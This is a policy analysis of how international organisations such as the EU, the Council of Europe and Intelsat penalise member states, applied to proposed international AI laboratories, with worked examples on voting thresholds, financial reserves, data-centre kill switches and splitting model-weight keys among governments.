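The freeze also gave the opposition a useful argument, since Magyar could campaign on a promise to recover the funds, but it may not have caused the change of government. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament and an opponent of Orbán, argued in the November debate that his "mafia state" collapsed once the EU money stopped. But Orbán stayed in office for more than three years after the freeze began, and voters had other reasons to want a change. The money probably influenced the speed and detail of Magyar's reforms more than whether he wanted them.

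The Court of Justice can also fine a member that disobeys it, and governments have no vote on the fine. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. The fine secured a partial retreat, as the government abolished the chamber the following year but replaced it with a similar body. The Court halved the fine in April 2023. In June 2024 it fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a 2020 ruling on asylum seekers. Orbán refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds, but he still kept the policy.

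An AI laboratory could freeze a member's computing time or access to new models in the same way, by a majority that one ally of that member cannot block. It should be careful about what else requires unanimity, because a member that has lost its computing time but can still veto the budget or the choice of director could use that veto to get the time back without changing its conduct.

### The blueprint for a "CERN for AI"

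*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a European laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its founders would be EU countries and trusted partners, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

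Each member would send a political representative to a board that appoints the Executive Director and makes the main strategic decisions. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested. Two independent boards of experts would advise the politicians and audit the laboratory, and the Executive Director would run it from day to day.

The proposal has two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and work only with less sensitive material, such as basic research and products that run on the laboratory's own servers. The laboratory could also turn away a company from a full member state if the company had worrying ties to a government the laboratory did not trust.

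Tiered membership limits the damage a hostile member can do before anyone has to prove misconduct. A partial member that turned hostile would never have had access to the most dangerous models. A full member under suspicion could be demoted to a lower tier, losing its access to secrets while its engineers carried on with other work. CERN's partial freeze on work with JINR had a similar effect. Demotion would not take back a model that a member had already copied, so the founders should still admit full members sparingly.

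Petropoulos and colleagues also want clear rules for disciplining members, which they think many international institutions lack. They propose a ladder of penalties:

1. temporary suspension of voting rights;
2. restricted access to sensitive technology;
3. expulsion for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission.

This is more flexible than CERN's treaty, and it explicitly makes leaking technology a ground for expulsion.

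However, the ladder begins with the penalty that matters least after a leak, when the laboratory would need to restrict access first. Suspending a government's vote first would make sense if it was only obstructing the budget. The founders could match each penalty to a type of breach instead of requiring the laboratory to apply the penalties in order.

They should also set deadlines. Article 7 has steps too, and for years the EU did not complete even the lowest one. If the laboratory's board had to vote within, say, thirty days of receiving a complaint, hesitant governments could not delay the vote by holding another hearing.

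### What the blueprint leaves open

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that strategic decisions, such as changes to operations or the admission of new members, could require a supermajority of the full members and another of the founding members. They leave the threshold to negotiations among the founders and do not say whether penalties would count as strategic decisions.

If penalties did count, the double majority would make founders harder to punish. Suppose the laboratory has 20 full members, 12 of them founders, and expulsion requires two-thirds of all full members and two-thirds of the founders. To expel a founder, the others would need 14 of the 20 votes and 8 of the 12. The accused founder could block expulsion with any six allies, or with only four if they were all founders. An accused latecomer would need any six allies, or five founders. The arrangement suits the purpose Petropoulos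 and colleagues give for it, which is to protect the original mission when new members arrive. It works badly if a founder becomes the problem. Members can change after joining, as Hungary did in the EU after being a well-behaved candidate.

The blueprint doesn't say whether an accused member state could vote on its own case. The founders could follow Article 7 and exclude that state from the vote. They would give up little by doing so, and the exclusion would matter most if votes depend on investment. They could also leave out the unanimity requirement that stopped the EU from finding a breach.

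It is also unclear who would decide that a member had broken the rules. In the EU, politicians decide this, and a member's allies can vote to protect it regardless of the evidence. The laboratory could have the experts who audit its security establish the facts, and leave politicians to choose a penalty. The politicians would appoint some of these experts, so one large bloc might still fill the panel with its supporters. Staggered terms, which Petropoulos and colleagues already propose, would slow that down.

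Each country's representative would need approval from a supermajority of the board, a rule that might end up working as a penalty. Members could use it to keep out a known intelligence officer, but they could also reject everyone nominated by a government they disliked. That government would lose its say without any finding against it, much as South Africa did in the UN General Assembly. The founders could prevent this by allowing the board to object only to individuals, for stated security reasons, and by letting a deputy cast the country's vote if its nominee is rejected.

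Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that membership might also depend on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. This would help to keep out governments that were likely to misuse AI, but it would expose the laboratory to disputes like the one over Hungary, in which EU governments disagreed for years about whether the country was breaching these values. It is easier to show that a country refused a security audit or connected an unauthorised device. Values might be a better test for admission than for expulsion, because any doubt can keep a country out but makes it harder to expel an existing member.

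The ladder would also be much less effective if the laboratory gave its models away. According to the blueprint, the laboratory could publish its models openly at first. As they became more dangerous, it would license the weights to selected companies, keeping only the most dangerous models on its own servers and selling access to them. The laboratory could immediately cut off a member's access to a model on its servers. If it cancelled a company's licence, the company would still have the weights, and its government might order it to hand over a copy. The founders should therefore count each licence as a transfer of technology to the country where the company is based.

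### What it would mean to be an EU body

The blueprint's preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research body that can combine money from the EU, governments and companies. Its web edition, Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, explains that a Joint Undertaking would be quicker to set up than an organisation with its own treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

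A Joint Undertaking rests on an EU regulation, which the Council adopts by qualified majority and can amend the same way. If the founders left out a penalty, the EU governments could add it later without the consent of the state it was aimed at. At CERN, that state could block the amendment. Participating countries outside the EU would have reason to worry, because they have no vote in the Council and the EU members could rewrite the laboratory's rules without them.

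EU members would also be subject to the Court of Justice. If a member seized equipment or withheld information that the regulation required it to share, the Commission could sue it and eventually ask the court to fine it. The member could challenge an unfair penalty in the same court, which might make governments more willing to accept strict rules.

Ordinary court cases would take too long to protect an AI laboratory. Three and a half years passed between the Court's asylum ruling against Hungary and the fine for ignoring it. Emergency orders are much faster. The Court ordered Poland to suspend its disciplinary chamber in July 2021 and began fining it in October. A similar order could require a government to reopen a data centre within weeks, though a government that had decided to defy the Court might be willing to pay the fines.

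A leak to a member's own intelligence service would be harder to deal with. EU law allows a government to withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. The Court reads such exceptions narrowly, but its judges might have to rule on a secret programme without seeing the documents that would prove it existed.

The EU's auditors and fraud prosecutors could trace the laboratory's spending, and the budget regulation could stop EU grants to institutes in a member state, as it did for Hungarian universities. These rules would catch a government that overcharged for a data centre, but they were not designed to catch one that copied a model, because the copying would not appear in the accounts. The laboratory's own regulation would have to make security breaches a ground for withholding funds or access. Under the Court of Justice's 2022 reasoning, such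 a rule should be easier to defend as protection for the laboratory than as a second Article 7.

The United Kingdom and Canada could join by association, as the United Kingdom did with EuroHPC, but the Commission cannot bring infringement cases against countries outside the EU. If Canada copied one of the laboratory's models, the laboratory could cut off Canada's access and perhaps keep its investment. The laboratory could claim damages only if Canada had agreed in advance to let a court or panel award them.

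The EU has excluded associated countries fairly easily. It kept the United Kingdom out of Horizon Europe until 2024 during a dispute over Northern Ireland, and it excluded Switzerland in 2021 after the Swiss abandoned talks on a wider treaty. Neither country had broken the research programme's rules. Meanwhile, Hungary kept its vote in the Council through eight years of Article 7 proceedings. An outside partner in the AI laboratory could lose its access over an unrelated dispute about fishing or migration, while an EU member suspected of much more serious misconduct kept its seat on the board.

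Petropoulos and colleagues want like-minded countries outside the EU to be full members, and a British government asked for billions of euros would probably insist on equal treatment. The association agreement could set the same breaches and penalties for all members, rule out exclusion over unrelated disputes, and send disagreements to a neutral panel. But the Court of Justice insists on final authority over the meaning of EU law, so a panel judging the United Kingdom under an EU regulation might have to refer the main legal question to that court. British governments since Brexit have tried hard to avoid such referrals.

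## The Council of Europe and Russia: suspension, unpaid dues and expulsion

The EU put pressure on Hungary by withholding money from it, whereas Russia put pressure on the Council of Europe by withholding its dues. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU and had 47 members at the time. Russia stopped paying in 2017, and two years later it regained the rights it had lost over its annexation of Crimea. But in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the organisation expelled Russia and gave up its dues.

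### Three articles and two bodies

The Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) divides power between two bodies. In the Committee of Ministers, each government has one vote on membership and the budget. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments. It cannot end a state's membership, but it checks the credentials of each national delegation every year and can refuse them. Until 2019 it could also accept a delegation's credentials but suspend its members' votes.

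Article 7 lets any member leave. A state that gives notice in the first nine months of a year leaves at the end of that year, and one that gives notice later leaves at the end of the following year. The notice period therefore lasts between three and fifteen months.

Under Article 8, if a member seriously violates its duty to respect human rights and the rule of law, the Committee can suspend its right to be represented and ask it to withdraw. If the state refuses, its membership can be ended from any date the Committee chooses. Article 9 allows the Committee to suspend a state that does not pay its dues. In 1994 the Committee agreed to use this power once a state had failed for two years to pay all or a substantial part of what it owed.

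Under both articles, a penalty needs two-thirds of the votes cast and yes votes from a majority of all members. With 47 members, at least 24 governments had to vote yes. Abstentions therefore protect the accused state much less than they do at CERN, but a few states cannot expel another at a poorly attended meeting. An AI laboratory could copy this rule almost word for word.

### Crimea and the unpaid dues

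On 10 April 2014, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, the Assembly voted 145 to 21, with 22 abstentions, to suspend the Russian delegation's rights to vote, sit on the Assembly's leading bodies and take part in election observation (Council of Europe, *Parliamentary Assembly suspends voting rights of Russian delegation*). It left the delegation's credentials in place so that it could keep questioning the Russians in person (PACE, *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014)). The Assembly renewed the penalty in January 2015 by 160 votes to 42, the Kyiv Post reported. From 2016 Russia sent no delegation.

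The Russian government still had its seat and vote in the Committee of Ministers, because the Assembly had power only over its own delegates. On 30 June 2017 Russia announced that it was suspending its payment for that year until its delegation regained its full rights, according to TASS. Its dues were about €33 million a year. It still owed €22.3 million at the end of 2017, so it had evidently paid a third of that year's dues. It paid nothing in 2018.

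In October 2017 the Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, put Russia's share of the budget at 10% (Panorama.am's *Secretary General* (2017)), while The Express Tribune's *Russia praises Council of Europe amid bitter row* gave about 7%. The percentages are probably of different totals, since €33 million is 10% of €330 million and 7% of about €470 million.

Jagland told the Assembly in 2017 that losing the money would mean cutting the staff by 10%, and that this "can be done". In January 2018, Turkey stopped paying extra as a major contributor. The organisation had to find €14.8 million in savings that year because of this decision alone.

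By 2019 Jagland had a plan to cut €32.4 million. About 250 people would leave, and the organisation might freeze up to 30% of the activities funded from its ordinary budget, according to PACE's *Budget and priorities of the Council of Europe for the biennium 2020-2021* (2019). He meant to spare the human rights court, so other departments would lose more. He rejected a bank loan because no bank would lend without knowing how much the organisation needed or for how long, and he did not want the EU to pay for the ordinary budget. The Assembly's budget rapporteur suggested selling Russia's debt to a third party, but Jagland dismissed that too.

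The Assembly had been asking since 2008 for a compulsory reserve fund, built up from money left over each year, but the governments had not created one. In 2017 two of them even refused to let the budget rise with inflation. The others could have outvoted them, since a budget needs only a two-thirds majority, but did not. When members habitually seek consensus, one or two of them can block a decision even if the treaty gives them no veto.

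### The bargain of 2019

By June 2019, Russia had gone two years without paying its dues, and the Committee could have suspended it under Article 9. The Assembly was due to elect a new Secretary General that month, and Russia warned that it might leave the organisation if it could not take part.

At their meeting in Helsinki on 17 May, the ministers declared that every member had the right to participate equally in both bodies unless it was leaving or under a penalty from the Committee. They also reminded members of their duty to pay. Thirty-nine of the 47 governments supported the text, according to Agence Europe's *An important step has been taken towards an exit from Russian crisis*. The legal scholar Lize Glas (2019) argues that the ministers had no power to tell the Assembly how to run itself, because the Statute lets the Assembly write its own rules.

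The Assembly gave way on 25 June. PACE's *Strengthening the decision-making process of the Parliamentary Assembly concerning credentials and voting* (2019) bars it from using a dispute over credentials to suspend a delegation's rights to vote, speak and be represented. The motion passed by 118 votes to 62, with ten abstentions. It would have failed by two votes if the rule change had required two-thirds of the votes cast. The next day the Assembly accepted the Russian delegation without penalty.

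Russia paid its €33 million for 2019 on 2 July. It still owed €55 million plus interest for the two previous years, according to Agence Europe's *Russia resumes payments* (2019). On 3 July Jagland cancelled the cuts. In its announcement, the Council of Europe (2019) called the payment "the direct result" of the Assembly's decision.

### A surrender, or a way to keep the court open

Glas concluded at the time that "Russia has won". The Assembly's own monitoring committee had found a "manifest lack of progress" on its demands, and Russia still held Crimea. She wondered whether the Assembly would have been stricter with a state that paid less. A third of the members paid under €500,000 a year, less than the cost of one judge and two staff, so Jagland would not have needed to dismiss anybody if one of them had stopped paying. Delegates from seven countries, including Ukraine, Georgia and Poland,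 warned that the organisation was losing the trust of the people it was supposed to protect.

Supporters of the bargain were more concerned about the European Court of Human Rights. Anyone who had failed to get justice in the Russian courts could take a case there, but only while Russia belonged to the organisation. In April 2019 Jagland warned that 140 million people would lose this right if Russia left (Council of Europe's *Secretary General Jagland*). Many Russian human rights activists also opposed expulsion for this reason, according to the encyclopedia article *Russia in the Council of Europe*. The bargain gave people in Russia another three years of access to the court.

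The two motives are hard to separate because Russia was both threatening to leave and refusing to pay. The unpaid dues certainly forced a decision by the summer, because the cuts were due later that year and the two-year limit was about to run out. On the day it gave way, PACE also asked the ministers to use Articles 8 and 9 without delay if Russia still did not pay, so its members clearly saw the rights and the dues as one bargain. But the 46 other governments could have replaced €33 million a year for an average of about €720,000 each, so they probably gave way mainly to keep Russia in.

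The Assembly could have restored Russia's rights and kept the penalty for later use, so concern for the court doesn't explain why it changed its rules for every member. In October 2018 it had considered a milder reform that would have required a two-thirds majority for penalties, but sent the proposal back to committee. Russia wanted the Assembly to give up the penalty altogether, and the milder reform would have helped it little because both votes against its delegation had passed by far more than two-thirds.

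The change left the Assembly with few options between minor restrictions and refusing a delegation altogether. In 2024 it refused Azerbaijan's delegation, and in July 2026 Azerbaijan's president said he was considering taking the country out of the Council of Europe.

The Council of Europe was also vulnerable because its Assembly imposed the penalty but its ministers had to cover the unpaid dues. An AI laboratory would have the same weakness if a security board could suspend a member but a separate finance committee had to make up the lost dues. The laboratory's founders could require the same majority to abolish a penalty as to impose one, and delay any change until open cases have ended.

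### Expulsion in twenty days

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day, with 42 of the 47 governments in favour. Russia lost its representation in the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly, but it still had to pay its dues and obey the European Court of Human Rights, where the Russian judge stayed in office (Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022)).

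On 15 March the Assembly unanimously advised that Russia could no longer be a member. Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day, and under Article 7 would have remained a member until the end of December. But the Committee ended Russia's membership on 16 March, according to the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022). RFE/RL's *Council Of Europe Officially Expels Russia After 26 Years Of Membership* reports that this was the organisation's first expulsion.

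The expulsion shows that members can cut short a notice period, but its legal basis was imperfect. Article 8 provides for expulsion if a state ignores a request to withdraw, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that the Committee made no such request when it suspended Russia. Russia could also have argued that it was already withdrawing, but the Statute gave it no way to appeal. An AI treaty should explicitly allow members to expel a state that has given notice of withdrawal.

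Greece had used withdrawal more successfully in 1969. Army officers had seized power there two years earlier, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had brought a human rights case against the new regime. The findings leaked, and on 12 December, before the Committee could hold its planned vote on suspension, Greece announced that it was leaving. Because it gave notice so late in the year, its membership formally lasted until 31 December 1970.

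The Greek regime avoided a formal penalty but did not keep its membership. Greece rejoined in November 1974, a few months after the regime fell. A laboratory could readmit a country as easily after a change of government, but would first have to find out what the old government had taken.

### The court after Russia's expulsion

Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the European Court of Human Rights enforces, until 16 September 2022. The court can still judge what Russia did up to that date, including in the first months of its invasion of Ukraine. It cannot hear cases about later abuses, such as when Russian police torture someone or Russian soldiers harm a Ukrainian civilian. Victims of these abuses lost a court that could hold the Russian state responsible and award compensation.

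The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) requires Russia to carry out the outstanding judgments against it and pay its remaining dues, despite its expulsion. Russian officials may attend the meetings that supervise judgments, but they cannot vote. In June 2022, however, Russia passed a law refusing to carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March. The Council's Committee of Ministers can keep recording the debts, but it can no longer threaten Russia with expulsion.

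The treaty for an AI laboratory could likewise require members to keep protecting secrets after they leave. This would give the other members a legal claim, and perhaps grounds for sanctions, but they would need some way to enforce that claim. A deposit that the laboratory already held would be more useful than a promise to pay damages.

### How large a reserve would an AI laboratory need?

Suppose a laboratory spends €1 billion a year and one member pays 30% of it. If that member stops paying, the laboratory loses €300 million a year. To carry on unchanged for two years, it needs a reserve of €600 million, or 60% of a year's budget. The table shows how the required reserve changes with other assumptions.

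| What happens | Missing in year 1 | Missing in year 2 | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% member stops paying | €300m | €300m | €600m |
| The laboratory also cuts its spending by 10% | €200m | €200m | €400m |
| The other members instead pay 10% more | €230m | €230m | €460m |
| A second member, with a 10% share, also stops paying | €400m | €400m | €800m |
| The budget was due to grow by half in year 2 | €300m | €450m | €750m |

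The founders should take the last two rows seriously. Turkey cut its payments to the Council of Europe while Russia was withholding its own, and the cost of training AI models could rise quickly. Spending cuts would also hurt a laboratory more than a human rights organisation, because the laboratory might lose its lead over its rivals.

If the laboratory set aside 5% of its budget each year, it would take twelve years to save €600 million. The founders could instead ask each member to deposit two years of dues when it joins. The largest payer would deposit €600 million, which the laboratory could use if that member defaulted, so the others would not have to cover the gap. Deposits from all the members would total €2 billion, which may be too much to leave idle, so the rule could apply only to members that pay more than, say, 10% of the dues.

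The laboratory should be able to draw on a deposit automatically once a payment is ninety days late. If this required a vote, the defaulting member and its allies might block it. The member should also lose its vote and its access to new models well before the deposit runs out. Russia kept its vote in the Committee of Ministers through two years of arrears, so it lost little by refusing to pay.

Interest on late dues would not be enough to make a member pay. The Council of Europe charges 0.5% a month for the first six months and 1% a month after that (Council of Europe, *Legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership*, 2022). On €33 million paid two years late, this comes to about €7 million, which a large state can easily afford. A state that never pays its dues will not pay the interest either.

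A large payer might object that the reserve would leave it defenceless. If it had one vote among twenty and paid 30% of the costs, withholding money might be its only protection against an unfair majority. The founders could offer it a quick hearing before an independent panel that could overturn a penalty, provided it kept paying in the meantime.

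## Intelsat, weighted votes and technical locks on an AI project

Russia paid far more than most members of the Council of Europe but had the same single vote. Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run the first global system of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their stake, and the United States started with about three-fifths of them. The research group Forethought has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in which the United States would again hold more than half the votes. The other members could not outvote the United States to impose a penalty on it, so the proposal adds technical locks: kill switches in the data centres, and encrypted model weights that nobody could unlock unless six governments agreed.

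### Votes that followed the telephone traffic

In 1962 the US Congress passed a law to create the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that would set up a global satellite system with other countries. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed on 1 February 1963. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim treaty. COMSAT managed the joint system and held the American votes.

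Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international and domestic long-distance telephone traffic. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives that share as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders gave up these votes in proportion to their own shares, so a minimum of 50.5% implies a starting share of nearly 61%.

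Intelsat's interim treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), let the governing committee make ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the removal of a member, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States could block any of these decisions, but it needed some European support to pass one, because Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 votes between them.

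On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. The European governments could delay a budget for two months but could not stop it. An AI laboratory could use the same rule to give a minority time to object without letting it hold up a chip purchase for a year.

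Intelsat's committee could remove a member only for unpaid bills. A member whose payment was three months late lost its rights, and after three more months the committee could treat it as having withdrawn. The United States could have vetoed its own removal.

### The 1971 cap and the rules for removing a member

The other founders accepted these terms on condition that everyone would negotiate a permanent treaty later, when they expected the American technological lead to have shrunk. Negotiations ran from 1969 to 1971, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973. Article IX capped each member of the Board of Governors at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the other governors.

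A cap of 40% would still have let the United States block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes, because the other governors would have held only 60%. The negotiators therefore added a second way to pass decisions. The Board could act with either two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three allies to block a decision.

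COMSAT lost management of the system more slowly, because the 1971 agreement gave it a contract for six more years. For most of that time, Intelsat's Secretary General could sit in on major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. An AI project that hired a private developer would have the same problem. The developer might be even harder to replace than a satellite manager if only its engineers understood how to train the model.

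The 1971 agreement also gave Intelsat much stronger powers to remove a member. The Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote and the United States had no veto, could remove any state that failed to meet an obligation. The Assembly had to consider the state's reply first, but the removal then took effect at once. Removal required two-thirds of those present and voting, at a meeting attended by a majority of members. Eighty-five countries founded the permanent organisation, so a meeting of 43 could have expelled one of them with 29 votes.

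Each state also chose a telephone company or government office, known as its signatory, to invest in the system and pay the bills. If a signatory broke the rules and did not fix the breach within three months, the Board could suspend it and recommend its removal, and a meeting of all the signatories then decided whether to remove it. A signatory that left bills unpaid for three months was suspended automatically. CERN acts only once a member owes more than two years' dues.

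A state that gave notice of withdrawal from Intelsat lost its votes and seats immediately, although it did not formally leave for another three months. The same rule would prevent a departing member of an AI laboratory from attending meetings and reading secret papers while it prepared a rival programme. But a state leaving Intelsat had no further obligations beyond its share of existing financial commitments, so the laboratory's founders would have to add a duty for former members to keep its secrets.

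### What the cap could not prevent

Intelsat's members depended on the United States not to send its traffic elsewhere. Article XIV required a member planning a separate international satellite system to consult the Assembly, which considered whether the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly could only make recommendations, and the rule did not cover systems built solely for national security.

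In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed satellite systems separate from Intelsat. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005) recounts how Intelsat responded in January 1985 with a resolution urging members not to take part in any such system linking the United States and Europe. All 108 other members supported it. The US communications regulator soon authorised a competitor anyway, and the company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. The members never used the formal procedure under Article XIV of the Intelsat agreement, perhaps because they could not have enforced the result.

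By 1999 the United States accounted for about 22% of Intelsat's traffic and had about the same share of the Board's votes, so the 40% cap no longer affected it. It still had great influence, and that year it led the effort to privatise Intelsat, to which the Assembly agreed. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which stopped Intelsat from expanding its services to the United States until it had met detailed conditions for privatisation. A group of investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion.

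Some of this had support within Intelsat. Katkin points out that Intelsat's managers and many of its signatories thought slow decisions and pricing rules were holding it back. Undersea fibre-optic cables were also taking its telephone traffic. The cap limited what the United States could make Intelsat do, but not what the United States did with its own companies and market, which mattered more once there were alternatives to Intelsat.

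### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a proposal and includes a plain-English draft treaty. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI through training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Its members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

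The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. Forethought divides the equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
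| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models | 10% | Unclear |
| Outside investors | 23% | Governments only, not companies |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

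Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the United States would not accept less, and that if the project failed, the likely alternative would be American dominance with no international check. It expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong. In a footnote to another edition, Forethought adds that its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make companies solve the main safety problem.

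### What 52% of the equity would buy

The draft treaty lists enforcement among the major decisions. The United States could therefore block any penalty against itself, because the other shareholders would hold at most 48% of the votes. It could also block any amendment that would make the United States easier to punish. Whether it could pass major decisions alone would depend on who bought the 23% open to outside investors. Forethought does not work out these results, but they follow from its figures, assuming that shares without votes are excluded from the total.

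| Who holds the outside 23% | Votes in total | American share | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments hold all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments hold half, companies half | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies hold all of it, and the 10% for other countries carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the first case, America's allies would have considerable influence, because the United States would need nearly all of the other eight founders' 15 votes or the support of some outside governments. But if companies bought everything on offer, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, enough to choose the model's values, release the model and punish any other member over the objections of all its partners. If the 10% carries votes, outside governments would have to buy more than one percentage point of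 the equity to prevent this. Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages, so the United States might begin with more than two-thirds of the votes even if governments eventually bought all of it.

The requirement for six founders would protect the allies much better, because the United States would need the support of five of them however the shares were sold. It should be in the treaty text. But the requirement would also make the other founders harder to punish. If Germany leaked a model, for example, it could block a penalty with the support of three other founders. Nor would the requirement help the others punish the United States, which could still block a penalty with its 52%.

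The draft also has no clause on suspension, expulsion or withdrawal, so the members would probably have to rely on general treaty law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other parties to end a treaty's application to a state that has seriously breached it, but only if they all agree. One ally could then protect the state, as in the EU's procedure against Poland and Hungary.

The draft has another gap. Members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 operations, but the draft does not list that approval as a major decision, so a simple majority would be enough. The United States could therefore approve a rival run by one of its own companies. It could also raise the limit. Either step would resemble Reagan's decision on separate satellites, except that the United States would not have to defy a resolution.

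The founders could close most of these gaps by copying the 1971 agreement. They could limit the United States to 40% of the votes on the project's board, let all but three of the founders (six out of nine) overrule it, and let an assembly with one vote per state decide on penalties. The United States would have less reason to agree than it had in 1971, when it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. A country that controlled AGI might expect its lead to grow. The draft treaty could postpone permanent arrangements for up to five years after AGI arrives, when the allies might have little left to bargain with.

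### Kill switches

Forethought's technical locks are meant to protect the other founders if the United States takes full control of the data centres after they have produced AGI. Every data centre would have a kill switch, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to it. The draft treaty omits the switches, so it would need a clause to add them. That clause should make any change to the switches a major decision requiring the support of six founders. Otherwise the United States might be able to remove them by a simple majority vote.

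If any founder could use the switch alone, one hostile government could stop the project, or threaten to do so whenever it wanted something. A veto in the United Nations Security Council can only block a decision, but a founder with a switch could destroy billions of dollars of equipment. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that any one of the nine governments' switches is misused, perhaps after a coup or by hackers who have stolen its codes. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one switch is misused is about 17% in a year and 60% over five years. Requiring two governments to act together would reduce the yearly chance to about 1.3%, and requiring three would reduce it to less than 0.1%.

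Requiring more governments to agree would make the switch slower to use. If American troops entered a data centre, three allied leaders might need to assess the intelligence, speak to each other and agree within hours, each knowing that the decision could end the alliance. The founders could require fewer governments to pause the chips than to destroy them. One government might be able to pause them for two days, with a limit on how often it could do this, while destroying them would require six governments.

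The switch would also have to work when the host was trying to disable it. If the chips stop only on command, the host's soldiers can cut the cable that would carry the command. Engineers could instead make the chips stop unless they receive a new authorisation every week, so that cutting the cable would shut the site down. But if each authorisation needed signatures from six of the nine founders, a minority would have another way to obstruct the project, since any four could stop it by refusing to sign.

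Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse to let foreign governments switch off data centres on its soil. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed location, the eight allies could destroy at most half of the chips, and the United States would keep the rest. Since the project is supposed to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, half of its hardware might still be more than any rival had.

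No version of the switch would recover a copied model. If the United States copied the weights to military computers before the allies noticed, using the switch would destroy the shared project and leave the copy untouched. The allies might still threaten to use the switch, but the loss would fall mostly on their own investment.

### Splitting a key among nine governments

To make copying harder, Forethought would encrypt the weights, split the decryption key among the nine founders, and require six of them to take part in any decryption. It suggests splitting the key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

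For example, three governments can share a secret number, 7, so that any two can recover it but none can alone. A trusted computer picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives each government one point on the line, then erases everything else.

| Government | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 10 |
| Japan | 2 | 13 |
| Germany | 3 | 16 |

If the United Kingdom and Germany combine their points, they can see that y rises by 6 while x rises by 2, or by 3 at each step. Going back one step from the British point, they find that y is 7 when x is 0, and 7 is the secret. Japan has only the point (2, 13), and a line through that point can have any slope, so Japan cannot work out the secret alone. With ordinary whole numbers, a single share might still give a hint. Real systems therefore use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single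 share leaves every possible secret equally likely.

For a rule of six out of nine, the computer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Five governments that pooled their shares would learn nothing about the secret. In practice the secret would be a short encryption key, not the model itself, because each share in Shamir's method is as large as the secret. Nine governments that split a two-terabyte model directly would each have to store two terabytes. If they split only the key, each could keep its share in a safe, and they could store the encrypted model wherever they liked.

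This would change the balance of power between the founders. The United States would have one share of nine, the same as New Zealand, and would need five other governments to unlock a stored model. Any four founders could prevent this by withholding their shares. They would not have to prove a breach or win a vote on enforcement, so they could deny the United States a new model even though its 52% protected it from formal penalties. Six allies could also unlock a model without the United States if they had the encrypted file. American negotiators might therefore ask for a rule that their own share must always be among the six.

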